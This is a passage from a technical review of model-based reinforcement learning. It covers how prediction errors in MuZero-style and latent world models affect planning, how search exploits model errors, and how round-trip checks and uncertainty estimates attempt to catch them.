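A cleaner test would replace a trained TD-MPC2 agent's dynamics network with the true simulator and keep its value network, as Hamrick and colleagues did with MuZero. Lin and colleagues did not run this test. If the agent still planned badly, the value estimates would be the problem, and better dynamics would only lead the planner more accurately to states whose value the network overestimates.

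## Prediction errors that do no harm: a gridworld and goal-reaching agents

TD-MPC2's consistency loss penalises any difference between an unrolled state and the matching encoded state, including differences that don't affect any decision. Two papers from autumn 2026 tested how much harm such differences do. In both papers, agents planned well with models whose predictions were far from the real states, but only under conditions that a model trained on a single reward may not meet.

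### Noise on the details that matter and on those that don't

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built an 8 by 8 gridworld in which they knew exactly which details affected the task. A wall with one door divides the grid. The agent has to pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal on the other side, where it gets a reward of 1. The best policy takes 11 to 13 steps, and an episode ends after 60.

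Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six never affect the reward: a colour that stays fixed throughout the episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two objects that move at random.

Most of the models in the experiment compute the correct next state and add random noise to it, rather than learning to predict it. Each has one noise level for the six task dimensions and another for the six irrelevant ones. The noise builds up because each prediction is the input to the next. Combining eight noise levels for the task dimensions with six for the irrelevant ones gave 48 models.

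All 48 used the same planner, which tries every sequence of four actions. It rounds the task dimensions of each predicted final state to the nearest cell and looks up that cell's exact optimal value. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the real state and plans again.

Wang and colleagues measured each model's error over ten steps as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

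where $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the predicted value of dimension j at step t, $s_{t,j}$ is the real value, and the weights $w_j$ sum to 1. Equal weights give the total error. For the decision-relevant error, the weight of a dimension depends on how much the optimal value changes when that dimension alone changes, so the six irrelevant dimensions have a weight of zero.

| Model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
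|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant dimensions only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on task dimensions | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

The two noisy models differ by less than 1% in total error, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. Adding more irrelevant noise did not change the success rate, even when it raised the total error to 1.864, more than 90 times that of the model without added noise.

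Small errors in the task dimensions were harmless too, because the planner rounds positions to whole cells. Success stayed at 97% with noise of 0.1 cells per step but fell to 37% with noise of 0.35. Over four steps, the standard deviation of the summed independent errors is twice that of a single step, so if the true position is at the centre of a cell, a coordinate rounds to the wrong cell about 1% of the time with noise of 0.1 and about 48% of the time with noise of 0.35.

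Wang and colleagues then added seven learned models and ranked all 55 by error and by success. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a model with more error always succeeded less often. The correlation was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error.

These correlations depend heavily on the experiment's design. The planner uses only the task dimensions, so irrelevant noise cannot affect it. The 48 noisy models therefore amount to eight different planners, each tested with six amounts of irrelevant noise. The weak correlation for total error also reflects how much irrelevant noise the researchers chose to add. Among the eight models with no irrelevant noise, total error ranks the models by success as well as decision-relevant error does. The experiment is strong evidence that total error can be badly misleading, but it doesn't show how often this happens with models that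 people train in practice.

### New tasks, deeper searches and rare events

In a second task in the same grid, the fixed colour determines which of two cells is the goal. The other cell is a hazard that ends the episode with a reward of −1. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the colour and one with equally strong noise on the flipping bit. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the first task. In the second, the model with noise on the flipping bit still did, but the one with noise on the colour dropped to 82%, although its total error was slightly lower (0.310 against 0.333). With noise on the colour, the agent walked into the hazard in 35 of 240 episodes.

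An error that is harmless under one reward can therefore do harm under another. MuZero's loss would not train an agent on the first task to represent the colour, because the colour never affects a reward, a value or a good move. If the task then changed so that the colour mattered, the latent state might not contain it. Training new reward and value outputs would not fix this, because the representation network would have to learn to encode the colour.

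Wang and colleagues knew which dimensions mattered because they had designed the grid. Their attempt to estimate relevance from data failed. They trained a value network on a learned model's predictions and measured how much the network's output changed when they altered each dimension. The resulting weights assigned 39% to 42% of their total to the irrelevant dimensions, and the decision-relevant error computed from them predicted success no better than total error did.

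MuZero has to learn what matters from the same kind of evidence, although it doesn't compute such weights. When rewards are sparse, that evidence may not be enough to distinguish a key from a decoration. However, the failed estimate isn't a direct test of MuZero, because changing one dimension at a time can create states that never occur in the data, and a value network's output is unreliable for those states.

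Wang and colleagues compared searches of one, two and four steps. Noise on the task dimensions reduced success more in deeper searches, while irrelevant noise did no harm at any depth. Each extra step adds noise, and the number of predicted final states grows from 4 at one step to 256 at four, which gives the planner more chances to pick one that looks good by accident. A model that is accurate enough for a shallow search may therefore not be accurate enough for a deep one.

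The gridworld exaggerates this drawback. Its planner has the exact optimal values, so a one-step search with a perfect model finds the best action, and searching deeper can't improve on it. MuZero's value estimates are imperfect, so searching deeper can correct some of their errors as well as add new ones.

An error measure can miss a decisive mistake even when it is restricted to the right dimensions. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small on every dimension, and its total error matched that of noisy models that succeeded 97% of the time. But when the agent reached the key, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for carrying it, and the door opens only above 0.5, so every imagined route through the door failed. The agent wandered back and forth in the first room and never reached the goal.

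The predicted state without the key is hallucinated, since the same actions actually give the agent the key. The predicted return is also too low, so the planner rejects the only plan that works. This kind of mistake is hard to correct in a model trained on one sparse reward, because if the behaviour policy almost never gets through the door, the training data contain almost no rewards that contradict the prediction.

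*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* reports a similar pattern in a much larger video-generation model. In the four tasks it maps, hallucinations were most common in positions that the training data rarely covered. That model has to reproduce its observations, so the problem isn't specific to value-equivalent models.

### Learned models that neither error measure could rank

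Wang and colleagues also trained networks on 20,000 moves, 40% of them from an expert that sometimes acted at random. They varied how much each prediction counted in the loss.

| What the loss emphasised | Success | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions equally | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| Picking up the key and opening the door | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| Irrelevant dimensions | 40% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
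| Task dimensions | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Task dimensions only | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |

The two networks with the smallest decision-relevant errors were the worst planners. Both error measures gave the same ranking of all seven learned models, including two trained on less data. That ranking had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so models with more error tended to succeed more. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support using decision-relevant error to choose between learned models.

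Simply leaving details out of training can cause problems, as it did for the network trained only on the task dimensions. Wang and colleagues explain that its predictions drifted away from its training data. The network still took all twelve numbers as input, so at the second step it presumably received six arbitrary ones from its own previous prediction. MuZero is trained on its own unrolled states, which gives it some protection against this drift, at least for the five steps and the recorded actions that training covers.

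### VPFlow: latent states that only need the right value

*VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) tested value prediction on robot tasks from the OGBench benchmark, including steering through mazes, moving cubes with a robot arm and pressing buttons to solve puzzles. The agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without rewards and then has to reach a goal given at test time. It receives positions and other state variables in 17 datasets and images in 13.

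Hu and Xu charge the agent 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. If a recording reaches some state d steps later, the return for treating that state as the goal is

$$R(d) = -\frac{1-\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, the return is about −9.6 for a goal 10 steps away and about −63 for one 100 steps away. Because the return depends only on the number of steps to the goal, any later moment in a recording can serve as a training target without a reward signal or a search.

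During training, the encoder processes an observation, and the dynamics network unrolls the resulting state along the next 16 recorded actions. A value network takes each unrolled state and the encoded goal, and the loss compares the value network's output with R(d). The loss never compares an unrolled state with the encoding of the observation at the same time step. The method therefore resembles MuZero's value loss, except that each goal acts as a separate reward function. Two positions that are equally far from one goal are often at different distances from another, so learning many goals constrains the latent states more than learning one reward. Good results with VPFlow therefore don't show that a single reward would be enough.

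The planner looks 16 steps ahead. It searches over random inputs to a policy network rather than directly over actions. The network has learned to turn such inputs into sequences resembling the recorded behaviour. In most tasks, the agent carries out three actions before planning again.

On the 17 datasets with state variables, VPFlow succeeded 63.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.9% for the strongest model-free baseline. On the 13 image datasets, the figures were 37.6% and 27.5%. In the largest image-based maze, however, VPFlow succeeded 10% of the time and the best baseline 47%. Hu and Xu tuned VPFlow's training and planning settings separately for each dataset, and they took the baseline scores from the benchmark's own results.

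They compared VPFlow with three other latent planners, including a version of TD-MPC2 adapted to goals, on the 13 image datasets. The other three all scored zero on 12 of them. These planners train their latent states to match future observations, but they also search directly over actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of value prediction.

The results depend heavily on the type of search. With the same value-trained model, VPFlow averaged 28.0% over all 30 datasets without search and 52.1% with its usual search. When Hu and Xu searched directly over actions instead, the average fell to 10.0%. They attribute the drop to the search exploiting the model with actions outside the data. Errors in a value-trained model may therefore be harmless only near recorded behaviour, and staying near it may protect a search much as MuZero's policy prior does.

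### Larger latent errors and smaller value errors

Hu and Xu isolated the effect of the training objective by replacing the value loss on unrolled states with one that pulls each unrolled state towards the matching encoded state. On four datasets, this reduced the distance between the unrolled and encoded states by a factor of between ten and a hundred million. The success rate did not improve on any of them. It fell from 78.4% to 28.0% in a task with a robot arm and several objects, and from 79.2% to zero in an image-based task with one cube.

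This version failed in the cube task because its encoder learned to give nearly every observation the same latent state. It had no safeguard against this collapse, which the asymmetry in EfficientZero's consistency loss discourages. Adding a safeguard improved the results in later tests but did not close the gap.

Collapse can't explain the drop from 78.4% to 28.0%, because in that task the encoder passes the state variables through unchanged. But the two versions Hu and Xu compared also differ in how the value network is trained. In the value-predicting version, it learns from unrolled states and can adjust to their errors, while in the state-predicting version it learns only from encoded states. Hu and Xu did not test a version that matches states and also trains the value network on unrolled ones, so some of the benefit may come from that extra training rather than from not having to predict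 states accurately.

They then compared the two kinds of agent over 16 steps in an image-based task with several objects. They encoded a real observation and ran the same actions in the model and the simulator. At each step h, they measured

$$\frac{\lVert \hat z_h-z_h\rVert}{\lVert z_h\rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|V(\hat z_h,z_g)-V(z_h,z_g)\right|$$

where $\hat z_h$ is the unrolled state, $z_h$ is the encoded state of the real observation and $z_g$ is the encoded goal. The value-trained agent had a larger latent error throughout, but usually a smaller gap in value. Plain MuZero's unrolled states also drifted away from its encoded ones while remaining useful for control.

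This test covers only successful episodes, and VPFlow succeeded in just 33% of episodes in this task. It also covers only actions that the agents carried out, so it can't show whether the model overrated the plans they rejected. The gap compares two outputs of the same network, as did the value errors that Guei and colleagues measured in MuZero, so it misses any mistake that both outputs share. Hu and Xu did not compare the predicted values with the number of steps the agent needed to reach the goal.

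They argue that a planner only needs to rank possible futures correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same standard to policies. A small value gap along the chosen path is weak evidence of a correct ranking, because the ranking also depends on the paths not chosen.

### What latent distance can show

For a small error in the latent state, the resulting error in the value is approximately

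$$V(\hat z)-V(z)\approx \nabla V(z)\cdot(\hat z-z)$$

where ∇V(z) gives the change in value per unit change in each number. The value error therefore depends on the direction of the latent error as well as its size. Suppose a latent state has two numbers and its value is ten times the first. An error of 5 in the second number leaves the value unchanged, while an error of 0.3 in the first changes it by 3. The larger error could still do harm later if the dynamics network uses the second number to compute the next value of the first.

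Distance also depends on the units. If the encoder and dynamics network stored the first number at a hundredth of its size and the value network multiplied it by 1,000, every prediction would stay the same, but the error of 0.3 would become 0.003. The gridworld has the same problem, since a position error of one cell adds only about 0.02 to the squared error, while a wrong prediction about the key adds 1. In the model with noise added only to the task dimensions, the key and door flags account for about 96% of the error on those dimensions at the highest noise level.

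A small distance limits the value error if the value network's output changes slowly. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the value error is at most L times the distance. In the example, L is 10, so the error at a distance of 0.3 is at most 3. For a trained neural network, L is often large, and nobody measured it in these experiments.

Accurate latent predictions don't guarantee good plans either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) tested three trained versions of LeWorldModel, one of the latent planners in Hu and Xu's comparison, on a task with two rooms joined by a door. Their one-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions reached nearby goals more often. For distant goals, however, the least accurate version was by far the best planner, and the other two ended up farther from the goal than an agent acting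 at random. The study used one simple task and trained each version only once, so the order might change in a repeat.

In such cases, the problem may be how the planner scores plans. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner imagined five steps ahead and chose the actions whose imagined states came closest to a target. When the target was more than five steps away, planning failed even with the real simulator in place of the learned model. A route around a wall may first lead away from the target, so the closest state after five steps can be a dead end.

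A large latent distance shows that the dynamics network and the encoder disagree, but not whether the unrolled state is hallucinated. Researchers could test for hallucination in VPFlow's tasks with state variables, where the encoder leaves the observation unchanged, so an unrolled state has the same coordinates as a real one. They could check whether those coordinates describe a possible arrangement of the robot and objects. They could also run rejected plans in the simulator to see whether their predicted values were right, but Hu and Xu report neither test.

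## Longer searches that end in worse plans, and attempts to detect them

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran a planner's intermediate plans in a simulator to test directly whether further search improved them. They found that a longer search often replaced a plan that worked with one that failed, even though the predicted outcome kept improving.

The tests covered three released models: DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and JEPA-WM. These models predict the visual features of future images, so they are not value-equivalent, and their training penalises many errors that MuZero's permits. The results still matter for MuZero because its search also scores predicted latent states without checking them against the real environment.

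### How a search loses a plan that worked

Each problem consists of a starting situation and an image of the goal. The planner searches for actions with a low predicted cost, which is the distance between the predicted final state and the encoded goal image. In two of the tasks, Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. In a third, Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube. A plan contains 25 actions, and the model predicts one latent state for each block of five.

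The main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works much like TD-MPC2's planner. In each iteration, CEM samples 300 action sequences from a probability distribution and uses the model to predict where they lead. It then fits a new distribution to the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost. After 30 iterations, the mean of the final distribution becomes the plan.

Tian, Wen and Li executed the plan after every iteration, always from the same start, and computed its true cost from the image the simulator reached. On Wall, the plans solved 56% of the 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the usual 30 iterations, while the true cost began to rise after the eleventh. The success rate fell less on Cube, from 68% to 64%, and on TwoRoom, from 80% to 77%.

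The search discarded more working plans than these totals show. On Wall, CEM found a working plan for 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, or 52%. Tian, Wen and Li call this percentage the adversarial rate, after adversarial examples in image recognition, images optimised until a classifier confidently assigns them to the wrong class. An adversarial plan reaches the goal in the model's prediction but not in reality.

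Like any planner that picks the best predictions, CEM also selects for prediction errors. Early in the search, the sampled sequences differ greatly in quality, so predicted cost helps tell good sequences from bad ones. Once most sequences end near the goal in the model, prediction errors account for more of the remaining differences in predicted cost. On Wall, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two sequences carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did by iteration 20. Ranking some pairs of sequences wrongly is almost unavoidable, as the exploitability theorem showed for policies, and 30 iterations compare 9,000 sequences.

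Tian, Wen and Li tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The seven include all three models and a second sampling planner, MPPI, so the effect isn't specific to CEM.

The adversarial rate probably includes some failures not caused by model exploitation. A problem counts as solved if any of the 30 plans works, so a plan close to the threshold for success can raise the rate by chance. Tian, Wen and Li also report that the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful one on every problem where they could compare the two. This is weak evidence of exploitation, because CEM lowers the predicted cost as it runs and the failing plan came later. The rise in true cost on Wall is stronger evidence.

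Wall is also unusual because its training data contain a mistake. In the images, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model therefore predicts only half the actual change in position, and the failing plans exploit this error with actions that are too large. After Tian, Wen and Li corrected the positions with the simulator and fine-tuned the model on them, success rose from 39% to 82% and the adversarial rate fell to 5%. The faulty model's loss on held-out data had looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake.

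Limiting every action to the range found in the training data is a simpler remedy, but it helped only partly. It reduced the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%, but the rate on Cube stayed at 16%. Only 3% of the planned actions on Cube were out of range, and the search had combined in-range actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

### Scores computed from the prediction

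An agent usually can't test a plan before committing to it, so a way to detect bad plans from the model's own output would be useful. Tian, Wen and Li took the problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and looked for scores that separate later plans that failed from later plans that still worked. They report each score's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen working one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

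| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the prediction and barely do better than guessing, which is understandable because the planner selected all these plans for a prediction that ends near the goal. A hallucinated state can also be as close to the training data as a real image is. This was true of the predicted end of all but one failing plan on Wall and 95% of failing plans on Cube.

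Detection has worked better on predictions that no planner had selected. Alrasheed and colleagues trained a detector for DINO-WM using only real transitions. They added noise to the encoded next state and trained a network to remove it, given the current state. If the network makes a large correction to a predicted state, the environment probably couldn't reach that state next. The detector achieved an AUROC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 in a maze. The predictions came from recorded trajectories, so the result doesn't show that the detector would work on plans that a search had optimised.

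The detector also ignores the action, so it can't catch a hallucinated state that would have been correct for a different action. With plain MuZero, a detector trained on encoded states could also flag nearly every unrolled state, including the useful ones, because unrolled states can occupy a different region of latent space from encoded ones.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* proposes three warning signals for a model that generates video. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the state has changed. The other two don't need a decoder, but they rely on the model making predictions by gradually removing noise. One measures how much the prediction shifts during the later steps of that process, and the other measures how much it varies with the initial noise. Each signal had an absolute correlation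 of about 0.80 with rollout error on 9,000 held-out sequences.

Plain MuZero provides none of these signals because it has no decoder and computes the next latent state in a single deterministic pass. A decoder like the one Guei and colleagues trained would make the first signal possible, but that signal could be misleading. Their Breakout decoder left out the ball, so re-encoding its images could change a latent state even if the prediction was right.

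### Reading the actions back from predicted states

Another check is whether a plan's predicted states fit the actions that are supposed to produce them. Tian, Wen and Li trained a small network g on real data to infer the agent's action from two consecutive encoded states. In their round-trip check, g infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones.

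The network predicts only the sum of each block's five actions, because two latent states don't determine the individual actions. An agent in an open room that moves right by 1, 2, 0, 0 and 1 ends up in the same place as one that moves by 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. On TwoRoom, the network predicted the sums with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A network trained to predict the individual actions reached −0.04.

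For a plan of H blocks, the mismatch is

$$r=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\right\rVert^2$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the predicted state before block t and $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the planned actions in that block. The planner then minimises the predicted cost plus λr. The weight λ adapts to the spread of the costs and mismatches among the current candidates.

In an invented example, a bad plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 5, while a good plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 1. Without a penalty, the planner chooses the bad plan. If the penalty is λ times the mismatch, then with λ = 1 the totals are 6 for the bad plan and 4 for the good one, so the planner chooses the good plan. With λ = 0.25, the totals are 2.25 and 3.25, so it still chooses the bad one. The check only has to penalise the bad plan enough to cancel the model's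 mistaken preference, and it can do this without classifying any plan as good or bad.

The table gives the results for the seven combinations with high adversarial rates. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is for the mean plan, while the success rates are for a sampled plan.

| Model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
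| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |

In Reacher, a jointed arm has to reach a target. The gain there is small, probably because the actions are torques, and their effects don't simply add up over a block.

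Stopping the search early worked less well than the check. Even when stopped at the iteration that worked best on the test problems, CEM alone solved only 56% on Wall and 68% on Cube. But the check can lower success when the planner doesn't need it. With CEM, it reduced success from 67% to 52% for JEPA-WM on PushT, a block-pushing task, and from 100% to 92% for DINO-WM in a maze. Tian, Wen and Li therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate before using the check, which takes about 50 problems.

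Replanning reduced the benefit of the check on Wall, where the usual procedure stops each search after ten iterations. CEM solved 88% of the problems by its second plan without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. An evaluation that allows replanning can therefore hide how often individual searches fail.

Alrasheed and colleagues had tried a similar network as a detector on Wall, and its AUROC was 0.49. They explain that the model receives the action as an input, so its wrong predictions usually still match that action. The two results may be compatible, because a planner chooses more extreme actions than recorded trajectories contain, and the predicted states may then no longer match the actions. Neither paper tested this explanation.

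### The same model can rank some plans and not others

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied planning by gradient, which repeatedly adjusts the actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. The paper used H-JEPA, a model with several levels, to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. The upper levels choose intermediate goals, and the lowest level chooses the movements.

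They ran the planned movements from 720 saved states and measured how far the robot ended from its intermediate goal in latent space. The average squared distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 adjustments, then stalled at 22.8 after 30 and rose to 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. If ε is this gap for a plan a, then

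$$C_{\text{predicted}}(a)=C_{\text{true}}(a)-\varepsilon(a)$$

An adjustment can lower the predicted cost by improving the plan or by increasing ε, and the later adjustments mostly did the second.

Liu, Fang and colleagues then tested whether the model could still be used to choose between plans. At 300 states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources and compared the predicted ranking with the actual ranking.

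| Source of the plans | Rank correlation | Best plan chosen | Average overoptimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 |
| Network that proposes actions for the goal | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 |

Choosing at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time. The model did no better than that on plans from the gradient search but much better on the other two kinds. This contrast may be partly statistical, because the searches had already pushed all their plans towards low predicted costs, leaving smaller differences to rank. The last column, which doesn't have this problem, shows that optimised plans had much larger errors.

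The resulting planner, CriticJEPA, generates proposals with a network trained on recorded behaviour, adjusts them slightly and uses the model to select one. Across three separately trained models, it solved 79% of the maze tasks without adjustment and 89% with five adjustment steps, compared with 68% for the original gradient search. In a test on one model, success rose from 84.0% with no adjustment to 94.7% with two steps, then fell to 90.7% with twenty. MuZero's policy prior has a role similar to that of the proposal network.

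### Applying the test and the check to MuZero

The test of executing intermediate plans can be applied to MuZero wherever a simulator can restore a saved state. A researcher could pause a search after 25, 50, 100 and more simulations, and record the most visited action at the root each time. MuZero chooses one action instead of a whole plan, so the test also needs a fixed way to choose the later actions, such as letting the same agent play on with its normal search. In games with chance events or an opponent, the researcher would have to average the results of several continuations.

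The adversarial rate would then be the share of positions in which the search found a winning or high-scoring action but ended on a worse one. Earlier experiments with large searches measured average performance, which barely changes if a longer search finds the right move in ten new positions but loses it in ten others.

The round-trip check would be much harder to apply to MuZero, because it needs latent states that retain information about actions, which MuZero's loss doesn't require. If two actions lead to situations with the same rewards, values and policy targets, the dynamics network may give both the same latent state. No network could then infer the previous action from that state, and the check would penalize plans that contain no harmful error.

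The opposite problem could arise on Atari, where MuZero's encoder receives the last 32 actions along with the screens. An encoded state might contain a copy of the latest action, which the network g could learn to read without using the action's effect on the game. If the dynamics network also passed the copy along, a prediction would pass the check even if the ball had disappeared from it.

The check is better suited to MuZero variants with a consistency loss, because their unrolled states resemble the encoded states on which g would be trained. But it only compares actions with transitions, so it can't detect a wrong value. It would probably do little about the overestimates in TD-MPC2, which seem to come mainly from the value network.

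Being able to recover actions from latent states doesn't guarantee good plans either. In an experiment in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026), a network recovered actions from consecutive latent states with an R² of 0.993. The planner then drew a straight line from the start to the goal in latent space and read off the actions along it, but it performed poorly. The states on such a line don't necessarily form a possible route. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) also concludes that how well actions can be recovered isn't enough to determine how well a model supports planning.

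### Tracking uncertainty through the search tree

Another approach is to estimate how much each prediction in the tree relies on familiar data. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) added such estimates to AlphaZero and MuZero. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, unlike the uncertainty of a dice roll, which more data can't remove.

The method starts with a local uncertainty η for each action in each state. In small environments, η can be roughly 1 divided by the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. In larger ones, it can come from random network distillation, which trains one network to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The first network trains on situations the agent has visited and usually copies poorly elsewhere, so a large difference between their outputs indicates an unfamiliar situation.

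A further network estimates the uncertainty u of the value at the end of a branch. It learns from the local uncertainties that follow a state, much as a value network learns from rewards. The search then passes uncertainty up the branch, one step at a time:

$$U_k=\eta_k+\gamma^2\,U_{k+1}$$

Here U is a variance, which is why the discount factor is squared, and at the end of the branch it equals u. For each action, the search averages the standard deviations from all N simulations through it:

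$$\sigma_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{U^{(i)}}$$

Since errors in a search tree are likely to be correlated, Oren and colleagues assume the worst case, that they are perfectly correlated. Under this assumption, more simulations reduce σ only if they reach more familiar situations.

Finally, the search replaces the average return $Q_a$ in its selection rule with $Q_a+\beta\sigma_a$. The agent seeks uncertainty when β is positive and avoids it when β is negative. In the earlier two-action position, the familiar action is worth 0.5 and the unfamiliar one 0.3, but the model's estimate for the unfamiliar one is 0.7. Suppose their standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.4. With β = 1, the scores are 0.55 and 1.1, so the agent tries the unfamiliar action and learns its true value. With β = −1, they are 0.45 and 0.3, so the agent keeps to the familiar one.

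### Experiments on seeking uncertainty

Oren and colleagues tested only the exploring version. One task was Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent moves down a row at every step and chooses between left and right. Only one sequence of choices reaches the reward in the far corner, and each step along it has a small cost. On a 40 by 40 grid, these were the results for MuZero:

| How MuZero explored | Runs that found the reward | Average steps until then |
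|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 0 of 20 | – |
| Uncertainty estimated from one prediction per action | 57% of 21 | 29,945 |
| Uncertainty passed up the search tree | 23 of 23 | 14,339 |

They also had AlphaZero write short programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The harder task was to output the input unchanged, and its shortest known solution requires choosing six numbers from 16 options each. The agent found correct programs with far less experience when it used the uncertainty estimates. It did better still when the visit counts were based only on what a program did to its input and output, not on the full program text. The benefit therefore depends partly on how "familiar" is defined.

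The MuZero results in the table don't show that a value-equivalent model can detect when its own states are unfamiliar. To test the search with a reliable source of uncertainty, the researchers ran the imagined actions in the true simulator and took the local uncertainty from visit counts for the real states. Only the value uncertainty came from MuZero's latent states.

In another version, the model learned to predict the real grid position, and random network distillation measured how unfamiliar each predicted position was. This agent found the reward in 95% of 20 runs without help from the simulator. But a model trained that way is no longer value-equivalent. Oren and colleagues state that extending the method to MuZero's own latent states requires assuming that uncertainty can be estimated meaningfully there. If the encoder maps a new situation to the same latent state as a familiar one,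 any estimate based on that state will be the same for both.

Because of errors in the dynamics, predictions after an unfamiliar transition may also start from the wrong state. Oren and colleagues propose treating all later predictions on such a branch as maximally uncertain, but exploration worked in their experiments without this rule.

### Avoiding uncertainty for safety

Oren and colleagues suggest a negative β for offline learning and for more cautious training targets, but did not test it. Similar penalties are common elsewhere. For example, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the mean and standard deviation of two value networks' estimates and favours actions whose mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation is high.

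An uncertainty estimate that helps an agent explore may still be too unreliable to help it avoid bad plans. An exploring agent can try an overvalued plan and correct its value from the result, but a cautious agent relies on the uncertainty estimate to keep it from trying the plan at all. If the estimated uncertainty is too high, the cautious agent may also reject a better plan and never find out that it was better.

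When β is negative, as in a planner that maximises $Q_a-\sigma_a$, the search will tend to pick plans whose uncertainty is underestimated as well as plans whose returns are overestimated. Novelty scores gave weak results on CEM's plans even though the planner in that experiment was not designed to lower them, so an uncertainty estimate that the planner is designed to lower may be less reliable still.

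### Errors that uncertainty estimates miss

Many estimates train several copies of a model and measure how much they disagree. Suppose that copy i predicts a value of

$$\hat v_i=v+b+e_i$$

where v is the true value, b is an error that all copies share, and $e_i$ is an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The disagreement between copies depends only on σ. The average of n copies has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n, so adding copies doesn't reduce the shared part. With b = 5 and σ = 0.1, the copies would agree closely and all be wrong by about 5.

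In another test on Wall, Tian, Wen and Li penalised plans on which the released predictor and four retrained ones disagreed. This raised CEM's success from 39% to 61%, well short of the 76% it reached with the round-trip check. Shared errors are a plausible explanation for the shortfall. If the retrained predictors learned from the same faulty positions, as seems likely, all five would underestimate the movement in the same way.

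Disagreement between copies of the model can also miss errors that the loss permits. In the earlier example with states s, x and y, the loss allows a copy to predict either x or y after action a. If some copies predict x and others y, a two-step search gives values of 4.5 and 9, and the disagreement reveals the error. But copies with the same architecture and training data may all predict y, and so agree. Visit counts would also miss the error, because the behaviour policy has taken action a many times.

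More data can even increase the estimated confidence in a wrong prediction. In the box example, every copy of a model that does not represent colour learns the same misleading reward of +1 for taking a box. As the policy takes more red boxes, both the visit count and the agreement between copies grow.
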